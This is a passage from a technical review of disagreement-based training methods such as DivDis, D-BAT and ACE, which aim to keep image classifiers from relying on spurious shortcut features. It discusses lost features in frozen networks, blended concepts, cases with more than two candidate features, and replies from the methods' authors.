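Results on tissue images from a new hospital also suggest that alignment can't replace disagreement. Lee and colleagues list an accuracy of 77.9% for CORAL and 68.4% for DANN, which trains the network body so that a second classifier can't tell the datasets apart. DivDis reached 90.4%. But the CORAL and DANN results are for alignment alone, and the proposal is to combine alignment with a disagreement loss. Daniels and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

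They also mention penalising distances among examples of the same class. Applying this penalty only to target photographs on which the heads agree might avoid the conflict, though nobody seems to have tested this. Cows on grass would then look alike in both datasets, while cows on sand could remain different.

### Features missing from the network body

A head can only use information that reaches it. If simplicity bias has already made the network body discard information about the animal, a disagreement loss applied only to the heads cannot recover that information.

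Yunis found evidence of this loss inside networks trained on the stacked digits and vehicles. Networks trained in early rounds relied on the digit, and probes on their middle layers recovered much less information about the vehicles than probes on networks from later rounds. The early networks had therefore lost some of that information well before the output layer. Blocking the easier features in later rounds restored some of it, but the same method brought no gain on larger networks.

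Pagliardini and colleagues report a more complete loss of the intended feature, using images of one digit above another. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then applied a published method that searches for a smaller part of the network that doesn't rely on the shortcut, which here was the top digit. Every part it found did no better than chance when the top digit was random. They conclude that the network had learned to ignore the bottom digit entirely, so there was no useful part to find. The method needs training data in which the shortcut sometimes fails, for example one that is right only 90% of the time.

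The problem is worst when engineers train the body first and freeze it before training the heads. DivDis and ACE normally train the body along with the heads, so the disagreement loss can push the body to learn a neglected feature. D-BAT goes further and gives the second model its own complete network. However, a trainable body can also learn to record which dataset an image came from.

A frozen body can still contain the useful feature. The tumour experiment with 12 classifiers succeeded on a frozen network whose output layer had left useful features unused. A body pretrained on varied data is more likely to have kept the concept than one trained only on the ambiguous labels. Engineers can check for the concept before training any heads by fitting a linear probe to a few labelled examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. If a well-trained probe fails, they need to use a different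 body or train this one further.

### Blended concepts

A head can also learn a mixture of the right features. On the plane task, a diagonal boundary agrees with the vertical rule on 75% of evenly spread target points and with the horizontal rule on 75%. These figures could look like two partly learned concepts. The mixture becomes obvious on points where the rules conflict, because the diagonal agrees with each rule on only half of them. DivDis's second head on the standard birds learned a similar mixture.

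ACE pushes decision boundaries towards gaps in the data. Daniels and colleagues defend this with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that many learning systems arrive at the same high-level categories because those categories reflect real structure in the world. If the hypothesis is true, a boundary that avoids dense clusters is more likely to match a category that people use.

Their results partly support this reply. On the standard birds, ACE's second head learned the background fairly well when the bound on the mix rate was 0.5, but when the bound was 0.1 it still learned a blend. Both versions push boundaries towards gaps, so the push alone did not prevent blending, and it also had to cover enough of the target data.

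### More than two candidate features

Real photographs can contain several features that fit the labels, such as the animal, the background and an ear tag. With too few heads, even a perfect disagreement loss can leave two of these features mixed together.

Extending the plane task to three dimensions shows why. Suppose three coordinates always have the same sign in the source data, and that sign is the label. The target points are spread evenly in every direction. A linear head adds up the coordinates with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and fits every source label only if none of the weights is negative. A second head with weights $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is independent of the first on the target data only if

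$$w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3 = 0.$$

None of the three products can be negative, so each must be zero. The two heads therefore can't share a coordinate. But one head can use the first coordinate alone while the other uses an equal mixture of the second and third. This pair has the lowest possible DivDis loss. If the intended concept is the third coordinate, the better head is right on only 75% of the target points.

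With three heads, each has to use exactly one coordinate, so the loss separates all three features. With four heads, at least two have to share a coordinate, so the loss can't reach zero. In a task like this, the number of heads should equal the number of features, but engineers rarely know how many features there are.

Few experiments use more than two features. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis heads relied on different coordinates in a three-dimensional task. On the collages, however, none of the heads classified vehicles well, even when there were four.

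Adding heads can't separate features that always occur together in the target data. If every cow in both datasets wears an ear tag, more photographs from the same places won't help either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar limit for invariant learning, which uses labelled data from several settings to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. If the shortcut's relation to the label does not differ detectably between settings, the stable feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. The theory predicts that a few varied settings can be more informative than many similar ones. For disagreement training, this suggests that adding photographs from a second desert where cows have no tags would help more than doubling the number from the first.

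### How the methods' defenders reply

The reasoning in Proposition 2 would give equally little cause to expect ordinary training to work. A large network could fit its training labels and still answer at random on held-out photographs, yet networks routinely do well on them because their inductive biases suit the task. Benoit and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that disagreement can be useful, but only with a suitable network.

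Pagliardini and colleagues say they meant D-BAT to look for the best rule among the few simplest ones, not to search every possible labelling. They hope the intended concept is among those few, even if it isn't the simplest. The agreement scores support this description, since trained heads had learned patterns that come easily to the network. But the low accuracies show that the few simplest rules can leave out the intended concept, because a network may have many simple patterns that no person would recognise as a concept.

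Lee and colleagues argue that the unlabelled data make the search manageable. Two classifiers count as the same if they give the same answers on every target photograph, which reduces an infinite set of functions to a finite set of labellings. But 100 photographs and two classes still allow $2^{100}$ labellings, so the reduction is more useful for deciding which differences matter than for making the search small.

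The comparison with ordinary training is the strongest of these replies, but it omits a practical difference. An engineer using ordinary training can try ten networks and keep the one that does best on held-out labels. With complete correlation, held-out source labels can't show which network has found the intended concept, so the engineer needs target labels to choose. For D-BAT on household objects, the best of the ten networks led by about 17 points. Lee and colleagues prove a bound for choosing among heads that also applies to choosing among trained networks. By this bound, about 400 random target labels are enough to find the best with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but an engineer with hundreds of target labels could also train on them directly.

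Benoit and colleagues propose making the methods less sensitive to this choice by giving each head a different architecture and pretraining. Heads with different biases would be less likely to miss the same concept. They would no longer share a body, as they do in DivDis and ACE, so training would take more compute. Engineers would still have to find the good head afterwards, but a few labels on photographs where the heads disagree may be enough.
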